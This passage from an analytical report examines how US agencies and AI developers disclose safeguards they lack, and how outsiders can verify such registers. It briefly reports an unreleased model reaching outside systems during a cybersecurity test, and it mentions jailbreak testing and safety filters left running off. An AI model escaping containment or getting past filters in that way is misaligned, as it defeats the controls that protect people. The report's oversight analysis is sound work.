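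The Justice Department has been slower still. In January the FBI had nine deployed high-impact uses and had not completed the required safeguards for any of them. Other parts of the department reported much the same for their own systems, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ Says AI Use Cases Grew Nearly 31% in 2025*. The department had still not posted an update by August, when FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) appeared. M-25-21 requires agencies to discontinue noncompliant systems but sets no penalty for continuing to use them.

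The same article reports that the FBI had 139 approved uses but listed 50 in the public inventory. Some of the unlisted uses may not have started yet, and the bureau says it will include new approvals in the next annual list. OMB requires an inventory only once a year, so a system can run for months before the public learns that it exists or which safeguards it lacks.

### Clearing an entry without adding the safeguard

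An agency can remove a gap from its inventory in several ways, only one of which is to add the missing safeguard.

| Change to the entry | Does the system now have the safeguard? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Report the safeguard as in place | Yes, if the report is true | Veterans Affairs' 90 deployed uses |
| Retire the system | It no longer needs one | ICE's "Hurricane Score", which rated how likely a noncitizen was to abscond |
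| Move it back to a pilot | Perhaps not | ICE's tool for reading licence plates |
| Relabel it as not high-impact | Perhaps not | Two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at Energy's Oak Ridge laboratory |

The licence plate tool had been operating since September 2025. In July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), ICE changed the tool's status to a pilot and removed all its safeguard information, without giving a reason. The deleted fields had all been marked "in progress". ICE may really have scaled the tool back to a trial, but anyone who saw only the July version would not know that the tool had run for months with its safeguards unfinished.

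The department also relabelled an identity tool for travellers as not high-impact and erased the safeguard information it had filled in, again without giving a reason. It did explain the new label for a visa database, describing the tool as an advanced search function whose results were not a principal basis for any decision. M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a written justification for every downgrade. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit, told FedScoop that such a justification is the least an agency should give.

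Some changes disclosed more information. Homeland Security reclassified one airport screening tool as high-impact and published its safeguards, though it marked an appeal process as not applicable. It also corrected the status of a translation tool used in immigration interviews from "pre-deployment" to "deployed", with a start date of June 2025. The correction revealed that ICE had been using a high-impact system for about a year while the public list either omitted it or described it as still in development.

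Waivers would be a more open way to keep running a system without a safeguard, because the agency has to publish its reasons and review them every year. But agencies rarely use them. FedScoop describes only one, for a document search tool at the Department of Energy's Los Alamos laboratory. The chief AI officer had waived the tool's independent review, although the tool did not need one because the inventory labelled it as not high-impact.

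By comparison, FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that the 2025 inventory has 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not. Many of those may never have been labeled high-impact, so 110 is not a count of cleared gaps. A waiver keeps the missing safeguard on record, and the agency has to justify the waiver again every year. Relabeling a use as not high-impact takes less effort because it ends the duty to have the safeguard.

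Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories, providing the best evidence on how often labels change. Of the uses labeled rights- or safety-impacting in 2024, 175 became high-impact under the new rules and 32 lost the stricter label. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, including one that helped FBI field offices sort threats. Eight other uses became high-impact for the first time.

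Most agencies, then, did not use the rule change to shed their obligations. But the comparison mostly covers changes made before the April deadline, when the pressure to relabel was lower. It also matches systems by name, because OMB's combined files left out the identifiers for 2023 and 2024, so it could miss systems that agencies renamed.

### Were the new labels corrections?

The agencies have a reasonable case that some of the changes were corrections. An official who labels a system high-impact before knowing much about it may well be too cautious, and every unnecessary label requires a round of tests and reviews. NASA told FedScoop that it had first identified three uses as potentially high-impact and dropped the label after a thorough assessment. The changes to the Copilot uses at Oak Ridge are plausibly corrections too, since Copilot is a general office assistant, although the Department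 of Energy did not explain them to reporters.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave the fullest defence in August 2026. It told agencies that AI for writing job announcements or evaluating applicants is usually not high-impact, even though M-25-21 presumes that AI used in hiring is high-impact. OPM's chief information officer wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any AI in hiring as high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

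OPM argues that the AI's output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. The official's review then supplies the justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT replied that a tool that assesses and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job, and that it should have ordinary safeguards.

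OPM's argument is sound only if a person actually reviews the output. At the city benefits office, caseworkers can send drafts unopened, so the review may not happen. An agency that drops the high-impact label because a person reviews the output is depending on that review, and should have to show that it enforces the review before it drops the other safeguards. Vought's memo is consistent with this, since it allows AI to be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision.

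Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, suggested to FedScoop that the test should simply be whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Officials would find that much easier to answer than whether the AI is a principal basis for the decision, and harder to get round. But the test would probably also cover many minor tools, such as a search function that an official opens once during a case.

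Sometimes the inventory does not hold enough information to judge a new label. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) listed a tool that would pull information from reports about the safety of children released from its care and recommend which reports to deal with first. HHS classed it as safety-impacting. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’ It stands* found a very similar tool in the 2025 inventory, with a new name and no mention of prioritizing reports. HHS had decided this tool was not high-impact because it only extracted data and checked that forms were complete.

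The new label may be right if HHS stopped the tool from ranking reports. But if HHS only deleted the ranking from the tool's description, a tool that influences which child gets help first has lost its required safeguards. The two inventories don't show which happened, and HHS did not respond to the reporters.

An inspector general can go further by questioning the managers. In September 2026, the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) reported on a pilot meant to detect fraud in pandemic loans. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency had not listed the pilot in its inventory. It also reports that SBA managers said the pilot was not high-impact, although it could flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and M-25-21 supports that position because it presumes that AI for detecting fraud in government services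 is high-impact. A properly certified pilot could still have gone ahead without the full safeguards, but the public would have known about it.

SBA's record shows how much a published list depends on the people who compile it. The agency released its first inventory in March 2026, and GAO (2026) found that officials could not say why it hadn't published earlier ones, citing staff turnover and a lack of documentation. SBA has since accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including better processes for listing AI uses and identifying high-impact ones. The inspector general will close them only when the agency provides evidence that it has acted.

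In most of these cases, outsiders noticed a new label only because they had kept or could find an older version of the list. EPA makes this a little easier by dating its files. Its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) shows a first release on 10 February and a spreadsheet dated 4 May, so readers can tell that there is an earlier version to compare.

Readers of a known-gap register should not have to do this work themselves. If the benefits office relabels a system so that a control no longer applies, it should keep the entry visible, along with what it had written about the missing control, as it would for a withdrawn promise. A councillor can then ask about any label that changed just before a deadline.

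## What do AI developers publish about safeguards they do not yet have?

US agencies have to answer the same questions about every high-impact system, but AI developers have more freedom in what they publish about the safeguards they still lack. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap that lists safety goals, most of them with target dates, and keeps a public log of every change to them.

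### From conditional promises to dated goals

The roadmap is part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks such as AI-assisted biological weapons. The first version, from September 2023, consisted mainly of promises to have stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous in specified ways. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

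Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Its announcement gave three reasons (Anthropic, 2026): tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted slowly, and a company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. The policy now separates the company's own plans, which include the roadmap and do not depend on what rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

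Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets the rules for the roadmap. The company must keep a list of "ambitious but achievable" goals, report whether it meets them and set new ones when it does. The board, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a separate oversight body) and all full-time employees see the full list, while the public gets a redacted version. The company may change its goals, but says it will try not to weaken one simply because it can't meet it. Every three to six months, it must also publish a risk report that covers any changes to the roadmap and any missed goals.

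Missing a goal has no set consequence. Anthropic calls the goals nonbinding and grades its own progress towards them.

### The forcing-function argument

Anthropic expects public goals to work as a "forcing function" that pushes the company to do work it might otherwise put off. Many safeguards need several departments to cooperate, and they can conflict with commercial priorities. A public goal should be harder for a busy department to ignore.

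Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, bases the argument on the company's experience with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. To stop jailbreaks, engineers had to build filters into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could be exempt, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities. Karnofsky believes the old policy got them to cooperate because everyone knew the company had publicly set the goal and its leaders supported it.

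Karnofsky thinks the same policy worked badly when its goals were out of reach. It implied that Anthropic would one day have to protect its models from theft by governments, which he doubts any company could do in time without stopping development, possibly for years. Staff did not know where to start. They were also under pressure to conclude that a model had not reached the threshold, because crossing it could have forced a damaging pause. He therefore favours smaller goals that a team can meet with effort. He expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to provide enough pressure, though he says this is still an open question.

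This is an insider's account, and nobody can observe how strong the filters would have been without the policy. Karnofsky himself is unsure that the filters deserved all the effort. He also worries that the policy drew attention away from many small, dull security measures by focusing on a few prominent ones. A public goal can speed up work on the wrong gap, so the benefits office should decide which gap matters most before it announces a date.

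### Eleven goals and what became of them

The roadmap began with eight goals in February, and the company later added three. The table is based on Anthropic's current roadmap (2026) and its archive of old versions, *Previous goals* (2026).

| Goal | Target | Outcome by 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Choose and start ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 2 April |
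| Write an internal report on data retention | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no further goal |
| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Met, according to an entry of 8 July |
| Complete the first stage of two security projects | 15 May and 30 September 2026 | "Broadly achieved" on 30 September, after one delay |
| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired on 19 October |
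| Find jailbreaks better than outside testers do | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Investigate attacks automatically | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Keep central records of AI development and analyse them | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Improve security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with parts added in October |
| Propose how governments can support embedded evaluators | 15 December 2026 | Open, added in October |
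| Propose ways to target the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | Open, added in October |

By its own grading, the company has met five goals and retired one, and the other five are not yet due. The log has twelve entries between 2 April and 19 October, and had no newer ones as of 24 November. Five entries report a completed goal, two drop or retire one, two add goals, one moves a date, one changes the wording of a goal and one corrects a typo.

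Only five of Anthropic's eleven goals are for controls, counting the search for jailbreaks as one. The others are for research projects, a report and policy proposals. Anthropic completed five goals in eight months, but only one of them was for a control. Of the remaining controls, it has retired one, and three are still open. The other four completed goals produced documents, prototypes or a decision about what to work on. They may be valuable, but a gap register should count them separately from controls, as it does missing documents.

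### The goal met early

Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders who find jailbreaks. In February it set a goal of developing an internal method that would match or exceed all the participants combined, and it had "moderate confidence" that it could do this by January 2027. It said it would judge the result in a report on whether the internal findings were more substantial overall than those from the bounty.

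The company compared an automated system with human submissions to bounties that targeted its biological weapons filters from 20 April to 11 September. Eight questions and three generations of filters gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

This is the best evidence on the roadmap that a gap has been closed. The best human submission is a demanding standard, and the company chose its test before it knew the result. The 24 comparisons are not independent, because the same eight questions recur in each generation, but such a one-sided record is unlikely to be due to chance.

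The scope is less certain because the February goal covered filters for chemical and biological weapons, while the published comparison mentions only biological ones. A strict register would keep the chemical part open until somebody had tested it, as the benefits office did with its tablets.

Each jailbreak the system finds remains a weakness in a filter until engineers fix it. Anthropic's entry has no figures for how many jailbreaks the system found or how many the company has since blocked, so readers know that the testing has improved but not how well the filters now work.

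### A delayed date and a missing part

The two security projects began in April. One was a small mock-up of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. The other was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. If an attacker secretly altered or replaced a model, its answers would fail the check.

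On 5 May, Anthropic postponed the first stage of the mock-up from 15 May to 30 September so that the same people could first work on its wider security improvements, which it judged would do more for safety. It also said that early discussions had made it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

The delay follows good practice. Anthropic announced it before the deadline, gave a reason that readers can question, and kept the old date in the archive. The new date was also within the six months that the February version allowed for answering the projects' main questions. The reason is in the spirit of Smith's rule, but Anthropic published no estimate of the harm prevented or the work involved, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

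In October the company said it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the mock-up. Staff had built prototype environments, measured how much these slowed work, and listed the controls the company would need. They had not focused on physical security, because they gave priority to other work. The archive nevertheless marks the whole goal as completed.

Read strictly, the first stage required only a list of components and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines, so "completed" is defensible. A gap register would still have a new entry for the physical part, much as G-7 records what the send-button block did not fix. On the same day, Anthropic added physical security at its data centres to another goal, but it gave its own growing data-centre construction as the reason and did not mention the unfinished part of the mock-up.

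The other project went beyond its research goal and produced a working control, which was not scheduled on the roadmap for that date. While building the prototype, engineers began signing all the text that models send within the company's systems, and the signatures have already exposed one harmless fault.

### Goals that an announcement can meet

Anthropic has agreed with many of its customers not to keep any of their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. In its February roadmap, Anthropic promised to complete an internal report on the problem by 1 April. Within six weeks of finishing the report, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one.

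Staff finished the report on 29 March. On 5 May the company announced that it would set no new goal, and with that it had done everything it promised. It said it was already working on a major project to improve data retention for some future models, and that other internal processes would provide enough pressure to finish it.

That may be true, but it is hard to reconcile with the argument for having a roadmap. If internal processes are enough for a major data retention project, readers need to know why other large projects need a public goal. The decision also leaves the project with no public deadline, so readers of the roadmap can no longer tell whether it is late.

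The goal on the pace of AI development is similar. By 15 January 2027 Anthropic will either publish a proposal or explain why it decided not to, so it can fail only by doing neither. This is reasonable for policy research, where no proposal may turn out to be good enough, but it would be a poor way to close a gap in a control. If the entry for G-1 said that the office would block unopened drafts by 31 March or explain why not, the office could meet its deadline with an explanation while caseworkers kept sending letters they had not read.

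### The retired alignment goal

Claude's constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave. The company's alignment goal, due on 1 October, combined several measures to check that training and behaviour agree with the constitution. Eighteen days later, Anthropic retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals are most effective for alignment. Anthropic's account of each part of the goal is more informative than its retired status.

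| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported in October |
|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | Done |
| Test each model's behaviour against the constitution | Done for all assessed models |
| Use interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in those tests | Done in all recent reports on new models |
| Check a representative sample of training data against the constitution | Done at first, but no longer routine |
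| Test the company's alignment arguments thoroughly | Done, but less than the company had intended |

In a gap register, the first three parts would be candidates for closure, the fourth would be withdrawn and the fifth would be overdue. The single label "retired" hides these differences and makes the fifth part especially easy to miss. Anthropic had called its earlier tests limited and said it would need more of them for its testing to count as thorough, but it has not set a new date for the remaining tests.

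Anthropic dropped the check on training data because it found nothing that other reviews had not already caught. A repeat on a recent sample also found nothing. This is a sensible reason to stop a costly check if the check is good at spotting violations, but a check that is bad at spotting them would also find nothing. Anthropic could find out which is true by planting known violations in a sample and counting how many the check flags, but it does not mention such a test in its explanation.

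Anthropic had also changed the same goal earlier. In February it said it would update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates". In July it changed this to within 90 days of deploying a model trained on the new text, and called the change a clarification. Suppose the company revised the constitution internally on 1 January and deployed a model trained on it on 1 May. On a plain reading of the old wording, the public would see the new text by 1 April, but under the new wording it could wait until 30 July. There is a good case for the change, since a draft that no deployed model was trained on may not matter much to the public. But it can postpone the deadline by months, and readers can see the change only because the archive has both versions.

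Without this goal, the roadmap has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic still expects there to be carrying out systematic alignment audits consistently by the time AI can automate the work of large research teams, which it considered plausible as soon as early 2027. The risk report after August's will have to cover the retired goal, and is due by February if the company keeps to its schedule.

### Field by field

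The eleven fields of a gap entry show how the roadmap differs from a known-gap register.

| Field | What the public roadmap has |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A name for each goal, but no number |
| Stated control | A goal for the future |
| Actual state | Usually nothing explicit |
| Scope | Sometimes, as with attack investigations that begin with cyberattacks on some products |
| First seen | The date of each version of a goal, but not when anyone noticed the gap |
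| Evidence | Little to show that a gap exists |
| Owner | An area such as security, but no person or team |
| Compensating control | A general account of current safeguards, not one for each goal |
| Planned closure | A description and usually a target date |
| Closure evidence | A clear test for finding jailbreaks, and vaguer ones elsewhere |
| Expiry of accepted risk | None |

The missing owners matter less to employees, who can read the full version and ask colleagues. The policy also makes one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for carrying it out as a whole. An outsider who wants to know why a goal is late can only ask the company.

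Many gap registers would do well to copy two features of the roadmap: its archive of each goal's earlier wording, which OMB's inventory of government AI lacks, and its statement of confidence. Anthropic was "highly confident" that it would finish the data retention report and only moderately confident about the search for jailbreaks. If Anthropic keeps stating its confidence, readers will be able to check whether it meets the goals it is confident about more often than the others. There are too few results so far to tell.

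The greatest weakness is the lack of information about the current state. One open goal, "eyes on everything", is to keep complete central records of all critical AI development and have AI analyse them for signs of theft or sabotage. A reader can infer that the records are not yet complete, but not whether they cover 95% of the work or 30%. A gap entry would name the kinds of work without records, or at least give their share if naming them would help an attacker. For the closure test, a tester could carry out a harmless but forbidden action in each system and check whether the records capture it and the analysis flags it.

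The goal for wider security is vague in another way. Anthropic explains that security depends on the weakest link, and then aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. How much that would help depends on the attacker. Suppose there are 20 weaknesses and an attacker has a chance *q* of getting through each one, independently of the others. If *m* weaknesses remain, the chance of a break-in is

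1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*.

For a weak attacker with *q* = 10%, fixing 16 of the 20 lowers the chance from 88% to 34%. For a strong attacker with *q* = 50%, the same fixes lower it only from almost 100% to 94%. The figures are invented, but they show why the goal should also name the improvements the company must make. The Pentagon, for example, bars contractors from deferring its most important controls.

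The roadmap has faults, but it is a clear improvement on what Anthropic published before. In October 2024, Anthropic described the safeguards it planned for more capable models, including 17 types of security measure. It gave no dates and said that many of the measures were already in place without identifying them, so outsiders could not have used the list to find a gap or tell when one had closed.

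### Did adjustable goals replace firm promises?

Critics object that Anthropic gave up a firm promise and got credit for a list it can edit. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new policy is "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", and that the roadmap's plans are fully subject to change. Williams and Freund also reacted negatively at first, mainly because dropping the promise to pause makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks.

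They became more positive after a closer reading. In their view, the old promise was weaker than it seemed, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. They had also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would pause. The stricter safeguards it had promised for later models were never clearly defined, whereas the roadmap has concrete goals, and people can assess progress toward them. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it won't follow.

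Karnofsky also argues that if admitting a model is dangerous triggers an enormous penalty, the people at the company who assess the model have a reason not to admit it. The same could happen with a gap register, since an office that had to shut down whenever it listed a serious gap would probably list few of them.

These replies justify changing the old policy, but they do not show that a missed goal should have no consequence. In aviation, an airline may fly with a listed fault, but only for a set time and under set conditions. Anthropic could similarly bar its most capable models from any part of the company that its central records did not cover by 1 January. That would disrupt far less work than a general pause, and it would give every department that wanted those models a reason to help complete the records. Williams and Freund suggest a milder measure, a commitment to minimum staffing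 or investment for the roadmap's goals.

They also point out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. The log contains evidence for both sides. It includes an awkward admission about alignment testing that the company could have left out, but it also lists a security goal as completed although staff had put part of it aside.

The policy change shows how a promise can drop off a gap register without being kept. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have needed protection against theft by governments once its models reached a certain level. That protection is now only a recommendation for the industry, so its absence no longer breaks a promise. A register should show the promise as withdrawn. Anthropic explained the change openly and says its risk reports will cover any gaps between its current safeguards and the industry recommendations. Those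 gaps can therefore remain public, but the policy does not require a date for closing them.

### Safeguards that were supposed to be working

A roadmap lists what a company still wants to build, so it will not include a safeguard that already exists but has stopped working. Anthropic's risk reports can cover some of these failures, because the company's policy requires them to describe the safeguards in place and any notable departures from the previous report.

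In August 2026, Anthropic reported that a safeguard had not been running on some of its platforms for eleven months, according to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company corrected the risk rating it had published in February and said that other unknown problems of this kind now seemed more likely. In audit terms, this was a failure of implementation or operation, which a list of future goals would not have revealed.

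TNW reports that Anthropic disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps, and that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of the risk reports but changed his mind. He wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company had revealed much that it did not have to, some of it alarming, but that his favourable view assumed it was not silently leaving out the worst. Outside checks could test that assumption, and METR (2026) has reviewed one section of the February report.

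A report published every three to six months is a slow way to disclose a gap. If the benefits office discovered in January that its send-button block was off, applicants would want to know before June. A register could show the failure as soon as publishing it was safe, and the next report could explain it.

A shortfall can also disappear when the developer changes or clarifies the rule it missed. In an October 2024 review of its first policy, Anthropic admitted four departures from its own rules on testing models. It had finished one round of tests three days late, changed some test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities, and not designed one set of tests to show a required safety margin. It began to track gaps in the techniques systematically, but dealt with the other three departures by changing or clarifying the policy,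 for example by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

Some of those changes were probably right. The company argued that short intervals led to rushed tests, and it judged the risk from all four departures to be minimal. But a company that changes a rule to match what staff already do has not enforced it, and should mark the rule's register entry as withdrawn instead of closed.

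### OpenAI and other developers

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's. Anthropic says two of them, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed within months of its first policy. A framework sets out which safeguards a developer intends to have, so it can supply the stated control for a gap entry. To complete the entry, the developer would also have to publish which safeguards are missing and when it will add them.

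OpenAI has made several partial statements about safeguards it does not yet have. On 18 November 2026 it described its safeguards from training to release in *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the company now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI also acknowledged that a July incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

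The word "most" indicates a gap if OpenAI means to monitor every use. The news account does not identify the unmonitored uses or give a date for monitoring them. Tools let a model act on other systems, so it makes sense to monitor tool use first. A register entry would list the unmonitored uses by type, such as conversations in which the model can only write text, and record whether OpenAI plans to monitor them or has accepted the gap.

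In September OpenAI stated a broader aim in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of the most advanced training runs that use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that standard an "aspirational north star" because AI is harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants. It said it was working on a framework to codify the practices but did not say there when it would be ready. OpenAI has not promised to meet this aim, so falling short of it is not yet a gap. There would be a gap if the framework made safety cases compulsory and a training run went ahead without one.

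A developer can also stop the affected work until the safeguards are ready. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned training run of this kind in August. An unreleased model had reached outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test, and the company was tightening its isolation, network access and permissions while it rewrote its safety framework. Unlike a target date, a pause protects people while the safeguards are being fixed. But outsiders can't judge whether the pause ended too early unless they know which controls had to work before the run could resume.

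Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, made a similar complaint to Fortune (2026) in September. He welcomed the temporary slowdowns but wanted predictable, verifiable pacing across the leading companies instead of ad hoc decisions. He also wanted the companies to use the time to add "serious preventative controls, which still seem to be missing". With a public list of missing controls, Adler could have said which ones were missing, and the companies could have responded about each one.

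## How can outsiders check a published register?

A councillor cannot tell from the benefits office's register alone whether its entries are accurate or complete. Retesting a sample of entries can show whether the open gaps are as described and the closed ones are closed. Dated versions of the register show what the office has changed. Finding gaps the office never listed requires an independent search.

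### Retesting a sample

Each entry includes a closure test that an outsider can repeat. For G-1, the reviewer borrows a tablet and a test account and tries to send an unopened draft. Open entries are worth retesting too, because an organisation can understate a gap. For example, the office might write in G-2 that the filter skips "some" attachments, when a reviewer would find that it skips all of them.

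The reviewer should pick the entries at random and not announce them in advance. Suppose a larger organisation has closed 40 gaps, and four of them are in fact still open. If C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, a reviewer who retests *n* entries finds at least one false closure with probability

1 − C(36, *n*) / C(40, *n*).

If four of a register's 40 closed entries were closed falsely, a reviewer who retests ten at random has a 70% chance of finding at least one of them, and a reviewer who retests twenty has a 95% chance. If only one was closed falsely, retesting ten would find it only a quarter of the time. An office with seven gaps should let the reviewer retest them all.

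A retest covers only one day, so the reviewer should also ask for the results of the office's nightly script. A long run of successes could mean that the block works or that the script is broken. The way to tell is to switch the block off in a test copy of the software and check whether the script reports a failure.

To check some entries, a reviewer has to read the records behind them. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company's summary of an internal survey on the use of its models had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, and it judged the evidence in the report itself inadequate. A reviewer of a gap register needs a similar verdict for entries that may be true but that the organisation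 has not shown to be true.

### Comparing dated versions

Reporters found many of the relabelled federal AI systems by comparing old and new inventories. This works only if someone outside the organisation has an old copy that the organisation cannot alter.

*Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records* (Reilly, 2026) proposes a format that would make such alterations visible. The document is a single author's first draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It expires in February 2027.

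The format relies on hashes, which are short codes calculated from a text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. Each entry in the register includes the hash of the entry before it. The operator publishes the latest hash at least once a day, and an independent service records when it received that hash. Nobody may edit or delete an entry, so corrections go at the end. If the benefits office missed its date of 31 March for G-1 and quietly changed the old entry to 30 April, the hash of that entry would no longer match the one stored in the next entry, and anyone who checked the chain would notice.

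An organisation can also hide a field from the public without being free to rewrite it later. For a field with name *n* and value *v*, the operator adds a long random number *s* and publishes only

*c* = H(*n* ‖ 0x00 ‖ *s* ‖ 0x00 ‖ *v*),

where H is the hash function, ‖ joins the pieces and 0x00 is a separator. The random number stops outsiders from finding *v* by trying likely values. The office could hide which file formats get past its filter, then give *v* and *s* to an auditor, who recalculates *c* and confirms that the description has not changed since the office published the hash.

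Reilly's register lists AI systems and events such as incidents and suspensions. It has no record type for a missing control, so the office would have to add one. Its signed statement about completeness is more useful for a gap register. The operator should publish this statement at least every quarter and state in it what the register covers, how the operator searches for systems, how many it has registered, and any "known gaps". Reilly uses that term differently from this report, to mean areas within the register's scope that the search method does not reach.

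The benefits office might state that its register covers all AI used in handling claims, that staff look for gaps by trying to break each written rule, and that nobody has examined the software at the outside call centre. If a councillor later found an unlisted gap in the office's own queue software, the office would have to explain why its search had missed it. A gap at the call centre would be less surprising, since the office had said it had not looked there.

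The signatures and hashes show that the operator made a statement at a certain time and has not changed it since, but they cannot prove that the statement is true. Reilly accepts that the format cannot detect a determined liar or reveal systems that an organisation never registers. The draft advises readers to compare the register with independent evidence such as payments to vendors and network traffic. It also warns that people may read a verified register as proof of a well-governed system, and tells software makers not to label one "compliant" or "safe".

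A small office can get much of the protection against unannounced edits without cryptography by emailing each version to every councillor and the local newspaper on the day it is published.

### Estimating the gaps that nobody listed

A reviewer can estimate how complete a register is by searching for gaps independently and checking how many of those found are already listed. The share already listed suggests what share of all gaps the register contains. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch suggests what share of the whole population they marked.

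Suppose the register lists 20 gaps. A reviewer who has not read it finds 15, and 10 of those are on the register. The register therefore contains two thirds of the gaps the reviewer found. If it also contains two thirds of all the gaps, the total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different gaps, so about five remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone makes the estimate rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% range of about 23 to 36 for the total, so between zero and 11 gaps could be unseen.

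The calculation assumes that every reported gap is real, that none opens or closes between the two searches, and that the reviewer can tell when both lists describe the same gap. Matching the lists can be hard because the office may have one entry for a filter that skips attachments, while the reviewer has separate entries for PDFs and spreadsheets. If the reviewer had matched eight gaps instead of ten, the estimated total would rise to 37.5 and the number missed by both searches to about ten.

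The two searches must also be independent, which is hard to ensure when the register is public. A reviewer who has read it will tend to find the same gaps again, making the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Deliberately looking only where the register lists no gaps has the opposite effect. The reviewer should therefore search before reading the register, and hand in the results before comparing them with it.

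The most serious problem is that some gaps are easier to find than others. Anyone can test the send button in a minute, but a promise in an appendix to a vendor's contract may take weeks to find and test. Suppose there are 50 gaps, 20 easy to find and 30 hard. The office lists 80% of the easy ones and about 13% of the hard ones, while the reviewer finds 60% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. The two searches are independent within each group. On average, the result is as follows.

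| | Easy gaps | Hard gaps | All gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real total | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| On the register | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by the reviewer | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| On both lists | 9.6 | 0.4 | 10 |
| On neither list | 1.6 | 23.4 | 25 |

The last column has the same 20, 15 and 10 as before, so the reviewer would again estimate that five gaps remain unseen. In fact, 25 remain unseen, and nearly all of them are hard to find.

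The reviewer could in principle fix this by making a separate estimate for each group, since 16 × 12 / 9.6 = 20 and 4 × 3 / 0.4 = 30. But the two lists will share no hard gaps, or perhaps one. With none, the formula divides by zero, and with one it gives 12 instead of 30. Searching in a different way from the office helps more. If the office started from its written rules, the reviewer could start from complaints, logs and interviews with caseworkers.

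An estimate of five unseen gaps is therefore more likely to be too low than too high. It doesn't measure how serious the gaps are, but it is still a good reason to keep looking. An office with seven entries has too few for any estimate to mean much, so the main benefit of the second search is the gaps it finds.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Very few outsiders can test controls inside an AI company the way a councillor can by asking the benefits office for a test account. In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access much like that of its own employees. The team has six people, who use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators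 to see the information and publish evidence and conclusions. METR may also comment publicly on whether it considers a redaction justified.

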